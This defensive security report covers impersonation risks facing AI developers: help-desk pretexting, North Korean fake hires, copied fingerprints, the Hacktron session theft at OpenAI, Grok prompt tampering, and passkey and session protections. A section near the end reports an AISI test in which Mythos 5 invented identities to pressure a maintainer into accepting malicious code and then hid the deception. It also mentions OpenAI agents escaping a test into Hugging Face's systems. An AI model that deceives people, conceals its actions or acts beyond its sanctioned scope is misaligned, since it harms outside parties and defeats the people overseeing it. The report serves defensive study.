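Impostors also call employees while posing as the company's IT desk and ask for their login codes, according to *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams*, a memo from the law firm Skadden by Junck, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues. The memo mentions a May 2025 FBI warning about people who impersonated senior US officials with text messages and AI-generated voices, then sent their targets malicious links.

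The 2026 edition of the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon, describes a common variation in which the attacker creates a problem, such as a flood of spam, then poses as the help desk and offers to fix it. The victim grants the attacker remote access to the computer. Verizon considers this hard to detect because the attacker runs no malicious code at first and often uses tools that the employer has approved. The victim has also already logged in, so the attacker may not need to get past the login.

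### Getting hired under another name

North Korean remote workers use stolen identities to get hired, so they don't have to impersonate existing employees. The company checks a real person's identity, then gives a genuine account to the worker using that identity.

The best-documented case happened at KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise deception. In July 2024 its chief executive, Stu Sjouwerman, described hiring a software engineer for its internal AI team who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the applicant had used a real American's identity. He had also used AI to alter a stock photograph to resemble himself.

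KnowBe4 sent a laptop to the new employee, who had passed its hiring checks. The laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived. Security software raised an alarm, and staff cut off the machine within about half an hour. KnowBe4 said that the worker had gained no access to its data because new employees started with very limited permissions.

A worker who behaves normally could last much longer. Verizon writes that some companies were surprised to learn these workers were among their top-performing recruits. Most of the activity Verizon examined aimed to earn wages. Some industry sources suspect that the workers also help state hackers get in, but Verizon couldn't substantiate this.

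American prosecutors have documented the scale of some operations. According to The Next Web's *The ‘synthetic insider’*, operatives used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, raising more than $5 million for North Korea. Courts later sentenced eight people in the United States for running "laptop farms", homes where they kept the companies' computers so that workers abroad appeared to be local. In a separate case in July 2025, a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme involving 309 US companies and $17 million.

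The workers sometimes obtained sensitive data as well as wages. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that one had accessed military technology files at a Californian defence contractor. The files were subject to export controls, so the contractor couldn't legally share them with North Korea.

A laptop farm can get past some of the checks that Helen Marsh goes through in a working day. The company recognises the laptop because it registered it, and an accomplice in the house where the laptop is kept can touch a hardware key when the login requires it. Impersonation would be harder in an office job that required fingerprint enrolment in person, though a state could still send someone.

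Nobody knows how many such workers there are, partly because companies don't have to disclose that they hired one. Verizon estimates that the workers have used about 15,000 possible stolen identities and that each typically uses three to five at a time. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Verizon also reports that Amazon stopped more than 1,800 attempts to infiltrate its workforce, and that delayed keystrokes were one clue. Other researchers Verizon cites have seen the workers move towards AI-focused jobs.

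### What the statistics count

Impersonation of staff is hard to isolate in the main statistics on data breaches and cybercrime because of how they group attacks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on nearly a hundred contributors, including law enforcement, insurers and companies that investigate breaches. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorised. An impostor who changed a system prompt without seeing any secret data would cause an incident but perhaps not a breach.

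The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) provides official figures for fraud, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. *Social Engineering on the Rise*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers the company's own investigations and comes closest to measuring impersonation of colleagues.

| Figure | What it counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,814 of 22,625 breaches (Verizon) | Breaches in which deceiving someone was central to the attack | Includes phishing that imitates no colleague |
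| 6% of breaches (Verizon) | Breaches that began with pretexting, an invented story that wins someone's trust | Includes fake suppliers and fake help desks |
| 24,768 complaints, $3.05 billion (FBI) | Business email compromise, mostly fake payment requests that seem to come from a colleague or supplier | Depends on victims reporting the fraud |
| 22,364 complaints, $893 million (FBI) | Complaints of any type that mention AI | Misses victims who didn't realise AI was involved |
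| 45% of cases (Palo Alto Networks) | Social engineering attacks that impersonated internal staff | Covers one company's caseload |

In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with software flaws and 16% with phishing, so pretexting is a fairly small route by comparison. The share that began with stolen credentials fell markedly to 13%, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately, as the security site Security Point Break (2026) explains. Earlier editions might have counted a call that persuaded a help desk to hand over an account under stolen credentials.

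The loss figures can be just as misleading. The FBI recorded more than 3,600 ransomware complaints for 2025, with total losses of only $32 million, less than a third of what MGM said its one attack had cost. The FBI says its figure normally excludes lost business and that some victims report no loss at all. Attacks like those on MGM and M&S cause most of their losses by halting business, so the total would include little of what they cost.

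AI may have made impersonation easier, but the figures don't clearly show it yet. Business email compromise involving AI caused about $30 million in losses, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, or roughly 1% of losses from that type of fraud. But the FBI applied the AI label only if the victim mentioned AI, and a victim fooled by a good fake has no reason to mention it. Verizon found that phishing's share of breaches had barely changed over several years, and takes this as a sign that AI may not be raising attackers' success rate against companies. Its data ends in October 2025, before the current generation of AI models.

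### Copied fingerprints and masks at workplace readers

None of the attacks described so far fooled a fingerprint reader or face recognition camera at a workplace, and the masks in the Air Canada and Le Drian cases had to fool people rather than machines.

Copied fingerprints have fooled a workplace reader in at least one well-known case, though the purpose was payroll fraud. In 2013 Brazilian police arrested a doctor at a hospital near São Paulo who had been using silicone fingers to clock in absent colleagues. Police found six of the fingers on her. She said she had been ordered to do it and complied to keep her job. The reader accepted the copies without raising an alarm, and the absent doctors got credit for shifts they hadn't worked. An investigation exposed the fraud.

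This confirms that copied fingerprints can work outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could enter as Marsh, because the colleagues had apparently supplied their own fingerprints and the doctor was allowed to be in the building. There is no similarly well-known case of an outsider using a copied fingerprint or mask to get past a secure workplace's biometric reader, and RAND's 2024 list of attacks doesn't include one.

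Attackers may rarely use copied fingerprints because they have easier options. Using a copy means turning up in person and risking arrest, while an impostor can phone the help desk from another country and try again the next day. Criminals can also buy access that others have already obtained. Verizon found that sellers typically asked around $700 for access through an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. At those prices, copying a fingerprint makes sense mainly against a target that keeps its important systems offline or protects its accounts unusually well.

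The other explanation is that attackers do use copies but nobody detects them. When a fingerprint reader accepts a good copy of Marsh's fingerprint, it records that Marsh came in. Nobody has a reason to question that entry unless she was on holiday or had already arrived. A company that discovered the copy might keep it quiet, particularly if it worked for the government. The FBI figures wouldn't reveal these cases either, because they cover internet crime and have no category for fooling a biometric reader.

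Even a complete absence of public cases would rule out little. Suppose each successful entry has a 1% chance of becoming public. If there had been 100 such entries, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or more than one in three. The 1% is only an illustration, but for covert operations by states it could easily be too high.

Rare use seems the better explanation for the lack of known cases involving ordinary criminals, who usually want money and can get it with a phone call. Most of them also eventually reveal themselves by demanding a ransom or emptying a bank account. Rare use is a less convincing explanation for states, which may want to enter a building undetected. AI developers have reason to worry about both groups, so they shouldn't treat the lack of known cases as proof that their door readers work.

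A company could look for evidence of impersonation in its own records. If the door log shows Marsh in the office while her phone and laptop are at home, or shows her entering twice without leaving, someone should ask her where she was. This check would miss an impostor who came in while she was on her way to work and left before she arrived, but it takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the impersonation as it happens.

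### Why the cases don't give a success rate

A case report can prove that an attack is possible and show which check failed. The KnowBe4 case, for instance, shows that a stolen identity can pass a background check, and that one case is enough to justify acting. Calculating a success rate would also require counting failed attempts, most of which stay hidden.

Selective reporting can make impersonation seem much more successful than it is. Suppose impostors make 1,000 calls to help desks and 20 succeed, a true rate of 2%. If half of the successes become public but only one in 100 of the failures does, the public record will contain 10 successes and about 10 failures, an apparent success rate of about 50%.

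These records can also undercount attacks. Amazon's figure of 1,800 covers only the attempts it stopped, not applicants who got through. Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported, that victims don't know about many more, and that its data is more likely to include publicly disclosed breaches. It doesn't claim that its findings represent all breaches. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the missing cases differ from those that people notice and disclose.

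The Le Drian fraud is unusual because the number of targets is roughly known. The fraudsters targeted more than 150 people and a few paid, which suggests a success rate of a few per cent, but those payments came to €55 million. Some targets may have known the minister much better than others, and some may have received a video call as well as a phone call.

Simulated attacks provide a proper count of attempts. In those that Verizon examined, the median success rate was about 2% for campaigns by phone or text message and 1.4% for email, though only 35 campaigns used phone or text, compared with 8,395 by email. These rates come mostly from mass campaigns, so a caller who has studied Marsh and picked one help desk worker might do much better.

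GAO counted its attempts too. If its 21 sites had been independent trials, 21 successes would put the true success rate above about 87% with 95% confidence, since

0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.87

But the trials weren't fully independent, because at every site the agents relied on the same courtesy towards armed police. GAO also chose the sites for their importance rather than at random. The tests took place before the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed security at American airports and government buildings. An AI developer's receptionist today might be suspicious of an unannounced police officer but admit someone who claims to be repairing the lifts.

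A developer that tests its building entrances and help desk against impersonation should have the testers use several cover stories, record every refusal, and repeat their attempts often enough that one unusually alert guard doesn't decide the result.

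## Recorded attacks on AI developers and their staff

OpenAI runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. In July 2026, three researchers in India from Hacktron, a small security company, took over the accounts of OpenAI employees and used them to propose a change to OpenAI's internal code.

### A stolen session at OpenAI

Hacktron's researchers began with OpenAI's community forum, where customers discuss its products. The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and users can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to find and exploit a flaw in that software. This gave the team the session tokens of people who had signed in, including some OpenAI employees. Mint, which carried a Wall Street Journal report on the case, writes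 that the researchers were surprised that the tokens also worked on ChatGPT.

An employee's ChatGPT account gave the researchers access to other services the employee had connected to it, including the company's private code on GitHub, a site for storing software. The researchers made a pull request there to add the team's name and some links to a documentation file. A pull request is a proposed change that takes effect only if someone with permission accepts it, and the researchers said nobody did.

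The attackers didn't need to imitate anyone's face or voice, because OpenAI's systems accepted the stolen token as proof that an employee had already logged in. Fingerprint readers and hardware keys don't help once an attacker has a token, but it does help to limit what the token can do and how long it lasts.

The researchers said they stopped once they realised they could read sensitive data, so they couldn't say for certain what the code store, named Monorepo, was for. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that it holds algorithmic secrets but probably not model weights. OpenAI said its review found "limited reads" of code changes and of private information about the code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, the researchers didn't study or download the source code.

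OpenAI blamed two faults, one in Discourse's software and one of its own. Its own fault seems more serious, because a token for a customer forum should not have given access to the company's code. OpenAI narrowed what forum tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. Tom's Hardware reports that it did so within 14 hours and paid the researchers $6,500. In its statement, OpenAI thanked the researchers for contacting it and did not mention any alert from its own systems.

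The unaccepted pull request is weak evidence that OpenAI's code review would stop an impostor. The researchers had labelled it as proof of a break-in, and it's unclear from the published accounts whether a reviewer rejected it or never acted on it. A hostile intruder would have disguised it as a routine fix, ideally in the name of an engineer who often makes such fixes. It's also unclear whether the stolen account could have accepted its own pull request, because the researchers didn't try.

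The speed of the attack is worrying. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News that it would have taken him two to three months without Claude. With Claude, the team needed less than three days. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had failed to exploit the flaw, but Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening and the new model succeeded the next day. Pedhapati's estimate is a guess about his own work, and a security company gains from such publicity. If he is roughly right, though, an attack that would once have required someone with months to spare, by RAND's scale, now takes no longer than the several days the scale allows a hobbyist.

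The researchers are experts and had a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking, which Anthropic offers to approved security professionals. But the security company ThreatDown told the Journal that criminals can buy illicit access to such accounts for as little as $800, which is within RAND's budget for a hobbyist.

The same month, OpenAI's own AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After the two incidents, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken a quarter of the company's production engineers off their projects to work on defence, and that they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues". He didn't say whether any of these would have let an outsider act as an employee.

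### Emails from supposed users and insiders

In May 2024, an attacker emailed fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to a single leading US AI organisation, according to *Security Brief* from Proofpoint, an American email security company. The sender posed as a user who was having trouble with an AI tool and said the details were in an attached file, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*. The file contained software that would have let the sender control the recipient's computer.

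Proofpoint thinks the sender probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. One clue was a request to be put in touch with "technical personnel", who would be more useful to a spy than support staff. Proofpoint didn't name the targeted organisation. Wikipedia's *SugarGh0st RAT* lists OpenAI employees among the targets, but Wikipedia is a weak source for a claim Proofpoint chose not to make.

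Strictly speaking, this was social engineering but not impersonation, because the sender claimed to be a dissatisfied user rather than a particular authorised person. Anyone can make that claim without learning a colleague's voice, job or holiday plans. A company that wants to hear about faults can't tell its staff to ignore strangers, but it can have them open attachments on an isolated machine, which works whether or not the sender is honest.

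In a more recent campaign, the attackers used the names of real people. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February 2026. The group emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank and asked for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July, it posed as two people who had left government: Lynne Parker, who had held a senior technology post at the White House, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, who had been an economist at the State Department. These emails invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls.

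The first messages were meant to lure the recipients, and later ones carried malicious files or tried to get their passwords. Again there were fewer than ten targets, this time at several organisations. Proofpoint concluded that the group was more interested in how the United States makes AI policy than in stealing technology.

Anthropic's own logins and door readers could not have stopped this, because the impostor used the company's name to deceive another organization's staff. The analyst had to notice the deception or write to the real employee at an address found independently, which is the email version of a call-back. A stolen mailbox could also help with a later attack on a developer. If an attacker sent a file to Marsh's colleagues from the account of a policy expert they know, checking the sender's address would only reassure them. Nothing in Stan's report suggests that TA419 has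 tried this.

Prominent people are useful to impersonate when the target is a stranger. In July and August 2025, a different China-aligned group posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Proofpoint says it regularly sees state-aligned groups impersonate well-known people. Inside Marsh's company, an attacker would get much further with her name than with Moolenaar's, though her name would mean nothing to a think tank.

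The evidence that China was behind the emails is stronger for the recent campaign than for the one in 2024. Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, its servers and its choice of targets. For the 2024 campaign, Proofpoint had little more than traces of Chinese in the attackers' software, and it said it couldn't tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

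Both accounts give the number of targets but not how many fell for the emails, so neither gives a success rate.

### A badge without its owner

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. In early December 2023 he was in China, where he had founded a start-up without telling Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in the United States on 4, 6 and 8 December. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be working from his office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the employee as an intern.

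The badge reader confirmed that the badge was genuine. A camera at the entrance recorded who was holding it, but Google's investigators didn't look at the footage until about 29 December. By then they had learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the start-up's chief executive.

Google also had an automatic check for this kind of mismatch. If someone's badge was scanned in one place while their account logged in from another, the system raised an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. It is unclear from the indictment whether Ding triggered this signal. He may not have logged in on the three days when his colleague scanned his badge, in which case the system had no second location to compare. Such a check can't detect an impostor when only the badge or only the account is used.

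The timing still reflects poorly on Google, which had already detected that Ding had uploaded company files to a personal account on about 2 December, while he was in China. On 8 December, the day of the last scan, he told a Google investigator that he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The door log recorded him as being in the office that day, but apparently nobody compared it with the pictures for another three weeks.

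Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023 using access that his job gave him, so the borrowed badge played no part in the theft. Google required two-factor authentication and registered devices, but Ding could meet both requirements without impersonating anyone. A fingerprint reader at the door would not have prevented the theft, but it would have made his absence harder to hide, because he would have had to leave his colleague a copy of his finger, as the doctors near São Paulo did.

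The scans are also limited evidence of how easily an outsider could enter with Marsh's badge, because Ding's helper was an employee. A guard who recognised the helper would have had no reason to ask questions, whereas an outsider would have looked unfamiliar.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The prosecution used the badge as evidence that he had tried to conceal what he was doing, but none of the charges was about it. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, let the trade secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

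On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. That is above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay restitution for Google's losses, which Miller (2026) puts at nearly $190,000 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

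Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen at the sentencing. In his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he had found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If the August description is fair, the case is more worrying, because Google took 19 months to discover the first uploads.

### Getting a change accepted

Both 2025 changes to Grok's system prompt reached the public, unlike Hacktron's pull request. Nobody has alleged that an impostor made either change, but they show how much one person with access could alter at xAI.

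xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed the February change, which told Grok to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump, on a new employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change the prompt without review. If confirmation depends on the person making a change to ask for it, it won't stop an impostor.

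By May, xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's prompt, but someone bypassed it. Newsday (2025) reports that an xAI employee made the change. It took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the company's statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For some hours, Grok brought up attacks on white farmers in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI didn't identify the employee and hasn't explained how they avoided the review, so outsiders can't tell whether someone using a stolen account could have done the same.

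Users noticed the problem both times. In February they could read the offending line because xAI left the prompt visible, and in May the answers were too strange to miss. A less obvious change, like the insecure code in Banerjee and Aarne's example of subversion, might have lasted much longer.

xAI promised a stricter review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to The Seattle Medium. The monitoring team seems a sensible answer to an edit made at three in the morning. Publishing the prompts lets thousands of strangers look for mistakes, but only if the published text is the text in use. Someone who can bypass the review might also be able to change the live prompt and leave the public copy alone.

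In late July 2026, AI agents tried to pressure a code reviewer during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the capabilities of advanced models. According to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It researched the project's developers and used false identities to seek their approval. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) adds that the identities were meant to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes are accepted.

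People on the project recognized the deception. Mythos 5 then tried to hide what it had done and carried on under another new identity, without success. Nobody had told it to approach anyone outside the test.

AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July, during which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no real harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the 19 actions came from ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The count includes unsanctioned actions of any kind, so 8% is not the rate at which the models invent identities.

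The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and given them internet access, and it hadn't explicitly told them what not to do there, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, though it hadn't expected anything so severe. The case is better evidence of what a malicious person could get such a model to do than of what the ordinary version does unasked.

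Invented supporters would be less useful inside Marsh's company, where each account belongs to someone the company hired. An attacker who wanted a second approval there would have to steal a second account or deceive its owner. On an open-source project, accounts are free, so three people who favour a change may be one attacker. AI developers use a great deal of outside software, and a harmful change that a volunteer accepts could reach them as a routine update. Pedhapati made a similar point about Hacktron's route through the forum, saying that an attacker who can't find a flaw in OpenAI's code can go "one step down" to a supplier.

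The maintainer also had an advantage over a help desk worker, because someone who reads a proposed change and finds it harmful can refuse it without working out who sent it. A help desk worker who takes a call about Marsh's lost key can examine only the caller's claim to be Marsh.

### Which checks held

| Case | Route | Target | Check that failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Stolen employee sessions | Internal code | Limits on tokens failed; the change still needed someone to accept it |
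| US AI organisation, May 2024 | Email from a supposed user | People tied to the organisation | Not reported |
| TA419, from February 2026 | Emails in the names of real people | AI policy experts | Not reported |
| Google, December 2023 | Colleague scanned an absent employee's badge | Door log | Badge reader failed; camera footage later exposed it |
| xAI, February and May 2025 | Own access; no impostor alleged | Grok's system prompt | Confirmation or review failed; users noticed |
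| AISI test, July 2026 | AI agents with invented identities | Open-source project | People on the project refused the code |

No one in these cases is known to have used a copied fingerprint, a mask or a cloned voice. That fits the wider record, though six cases are too few to prove much.

Somebody impersonated a particular employee in the developer's own systems in only two of the six cases, those at OpenAI and Google. The people who did it at OpenAI reported themselves, and the employee at Google was in on the deception. None of the six cases shows a hostile outsider impersonating an AI developer's employee and changing a model.

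Hacktron got as far as proposing a change from an OpenAI employee's account, and at xAI a change went live without proper review. An attacker who could do both at one company would have everything required, but these cases don't show that both were possible at either company. OpenAI's review might have stopped a disguised change, and xAI's accounts might have been hard to steal. Each developer therefore has reason to test the whole path on its own systems, from a stolen session to a released model.

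Some of these cases came to light quickly because Hacktron wanted credit, Grok's behaviour was conspicuous and AISI chose to publish its own mistake. An earlier break-in at OpenAI stayed hidden from the public for more than a year. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal chat forum at the company. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) reports that OpenAI told its employees that April but didn't inform outside authorities. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI believed the hacker was a lone individual with no ties to a foreign power. It is unclear whether the hacker posed as an employee. The break-in became public when two people spoke anonymously to the New York Times.

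## How login keys and account recovery limit impersonation

An attacker who tricks an employee into typing a password on a fake website can often log in as that employee minutes later. A passkey prevents this because the employee never sees or types the secret behind it, and so can't give it away by mistake.

### A passkey login, step by step

When Helen Marsh registered her hardware key, the device generated two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, for her employer's login site. The private key stayed on the device, and the public key went to the company. The public key can check signatures made with the private key but can't create them, so a thief who copied the company's entire list of public keys couldn't log in as anyone.

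Each login then has four steps:

1. The site sends a challenge, a random number that it hasn't used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device along with the site's address, and the device looks for a passkey registered to that address.
3. Marsh unlocks the passkey with a PIN or a fingerprint, which the device checks itself.
4. The device signs the challenge, and the site checks the signature with her public key.

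Recording one login doesn't help an attacker with the next, because the challenge will be different. Temoshok and colleagues require a challenge of at least 64 bits, which allows about 1.8 × 10^19 values, so waiting for one to repeat is pointless.

Suppose Marsh follows a link to a convincing copy of the login page. The attacker can fetch a challenge from the real site and pass it to her through the fake one. But her browser reports the fake site's address, and her device has no passkey for that address, so it signs nothing and the attack fails, even if Marsh doesn't notice anything wrong. If the attacker gets her to create a new passkey on the fake site, it will work only there.

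A six-digit code from a phone app has no such protection because it isn't tied to a particular site. If Marsh types the code into a fake site, the attacker can enter it on the real one before it expires. Temoshok and colleagues therefore don't count any code that people type by hand as phishing-resistant. They define phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". That aim is sensible because phishing training achieved little at UC San Diego Health.

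The address check relies on the browser identifying the site correctly. An attacker who fraudulently obtained a certificate for the company's real address and could redirect Marsh's traffic might get around it. US government smart cards use a stricter method that also defeats this attack by tying the signature to one encrypted connection. For most companies, this risk is small compared with the risks that follow login.

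### What a copied fingerprint can unlock

If Marsh unlocks her key with a fingerprint, the company receives only a signature, not the fingerprint. An attacker with a perfect copy of her fingerprint can't use it without the key.

The copy becomes useful if the attacker also steals the key. Temoshok and colleagues set rules for repeated failures. A device may allow five failed biometric attempts in a row, or ten if it has adequate presentation attack detection. It must then wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and switch off biometric unlocking after 50 failures, or 100 with detection.

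These limits are fairly generous to a thief. Suppose the sensor accepts 7% of fakes, the most that the guidelines recommend, and each attempt is independent. The chance of success within ten attempts is

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

and the other 90 attempts would take about 45 minutes, by the end of which success would be almost certain. As with the door reader, the attempts may not be independent, and the chance could stay as low as 7%.

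The guidelines allow at most ten consecutive wrong PINs, so a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN. But someone who has watched Marsh type her PIN needs only one attempt. Using a fingerprint instead doesn't remove this risk, because the guidelines require an alternative to biometrics for every user.

Temoshok and colleagues prefer biometric matching on the user's device, since an attack on a central system could affect many people at once. If matching is done centrally, the system must authenticate the sensor before the sensor captures anything. Presentation attack detection is required for faces but only recommended for fingerprints and irises. The guidelines bind US federal agencies, so a private AI developer would follow them by choice.

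At Marsh's company, a thief with her key and a copy of her fingerprint would also need her password and a registered laptop. The thief would also have to act quickly, because the company can cancel a key as soon as it learns of the loss. RAND recommends making it "very easy and blameless" to report a lost device. An employee who fears a reprimand may spend a day searching the house before reporting the loss.

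### Hardware-bound and synchronised passkeys

A hardware-bound passkey stays on one device, which is designed so that even software on the attached computer cannot copy it. A cloud service copies a synchronised passkey to the user's other devices. Both check the site's address, so they resist phishing equally well. They differ in how an attacker might copy them and in what happens when the owner loses a device.

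| | One-time code | Synchronised passkey | Hardware-bound passkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a fake site pass it on? | Yes | No | No |
| Where could an attacker copy the secret? | The user's app or the company's server | The user's cloud account | Nowhere, if the hardware works as intended |
| What happens after a loss? | The user registers a new app | A new device downloads the passkey | The user needs a spare key or account recovery |
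| Allowed at NIST's strictest level? | No | No | Yes |

Someone who talks a cloud provider into resetting Marsh's personal account might be able to download her synchronised passkeys. Temoshok and colleagues call this kind of recovery a potential weakness and also warn that some services let users share passkeys with other people. An employer can reduce both risks by managing the devices and cloud accounts itself. It can also refuse synchronised passkeys, because the data a site receives during login shows whether a passkey can be copied to another device.

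Synchronised passkeys are probably the better choice for ordinary customers, because people lose phones far more often than spies break into their cloud accounts. Hardware-bound keys are worth the inconvenience for a release engineer. OpenAI already gives its staff Yubico hardware keys, according to the FIDO Alliance, and has begun to require hardware-backed passkeys from individual outsiders who use its most cyber-capable models.

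Nobody can restore a lost hardware-bound key from a backup, so a company that relies on these keys will get more requests for account recovery, which is the procedure an impostor would most like to use.

### The 2022 attack on Cloudflare and Twilio

The best-documented test of hardware keys against real attackers took place at Cloudflare, an American internet and security services company. Cloudflare (2022) reports that on 20 July 2022 at least 76 of its employees received text messages in less than a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page. The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to have found it.

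Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the fake page, which immediately sent the passwords to the attackers. The page also asked for a one-time code, and at many companies the password and code would have been enough to get in. Cloudflare doesn't use such codes. Its logs recorded login attempts with the correct passwords, all of which failed because the attackers didn't have the employees' hardware keys.

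Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, an American communications company. Cloudflare found signs on the attackers' server that they were also targeting Twilio.

Cloudflare's logs are stronger evidence than the comparison with Twilio, because they show that the attackers had working passwords and were stopped because they lacked a key. The comparison resembles an experiment in which the same attackers tried the same trick on two companies, but the companies may differ in many ways, and Cloudflare doesn't describe how Twilio's staff logged in. Cloudflare also sells some of the security products that it credits.

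Quick reporting would not have been enough to keep an attacker out. Employees raised the alarm within about a minute, and the security team soon blocked the fake site on company devices, but resetting the stolen passwords took about 45 minutes. An attacker with a one-time code needs only seconds to log in.

After collecting the password and code, the fake page also tried to download a program that would have given the attackers remote control of the employee's computer. No one at Cloudflare got that far. The company believes its security software would have blocked the program, but the attack didn't test this. An attacker who controls a computer that Marsh has already logged in to wouldn't need her key.

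Longer-term evidence comes mostly from companies' statements about themselves. In a case study from the following month, Cloudflare (2022) wrote that nobody had taken over an account since hardware keys replaced one-time codes. In its report on the attack, Cloudflare also wrote that phishing had not succeeded at Google since Google introduced such keys. These claims are plausible, but they don't include the number of attempts. The FIDO Alliance's figure of three billion passkeys in use measures adoption rather than attacks stopped. The case for hardware keys therefore depends more on how they work than on statistics.

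### Stolen sessions

A passkey protects Marsh's login but not the session secret her browser holds afterwards. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI employees' accounts with stolen session secrets. Ending sessions sooner gives a thief less time to use a stolen secret but makes employees log in more often.

A newer defence ties the session to the computer. The browser holds a separate key and must repeatedly prove that it has that key, so a secret copied to another machine won't work there. Temoshok and colleagues describe the specification for this as emerging. The browser and every site have to support it, which may take a company years if it uses old internal tools. Malicious software on Marsh's own laptop could still act through her real session.

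The company can also watch for signs that someone else has taken over a session, such as a sudden change of location or typing rhythm. This monitoring intrudes on employees' privacy and will raise false alarms when they travel.

RAND's second security level requires employees to use a hardware key for every sensitive interaction, or to use it again for anything they attempt more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, after their last authentication. Suppose Marsh takes ten sensitive actions a day, spaced well apart. With a 60-second limit, an attacker who stole her session could take such actions during ten minutes of a 12-hour session, or about 1.4% of the time. An attacker on her laptop could wait for one of those minutes. Requiring a touch of the key for every action removes this window, but the key doesn't show Marsh what she is approving, and she may mistake a request from malicious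 software for one of her own.

Each touch of the key takes a few seconds, and staff may start doing it without thinking. Temoshok and colleagues warn that constant requests for credentials encourage staff to find workarounds. A company can follow both recommendations if it keeps its list of sensitive actions short.

RAND, which was concerned with theft, lists what should require a key: access to the weights, code that can reach them, and any code or settings that affect security. System prompts don't clearly fall under any of these. A developer that wants to prevent tampering should add system prompts and release settings to the list. Otherwise, an impostor with a stolen session could rewrite a system prompt without needing a key.

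### An attacker's own key

An impostor who gets into Marsh's account for a few minutes has good reason to register another login key. The stolen session will expire, but the new key will work until someone removes it, and every login with it will look genuine.

Temoshok and colleagues require users to authenticate again before adding a key, either at the highest level available on the account or at the level the new key will serve, whichever is lower. Marsh would have to use her existing hardware key, which an attacker who has only her session can't do. The company must also notify her of the new key through a separate channel. It must support at least two notification addresses for each account, which helps if the attacker is reading her email and deleting warnings.

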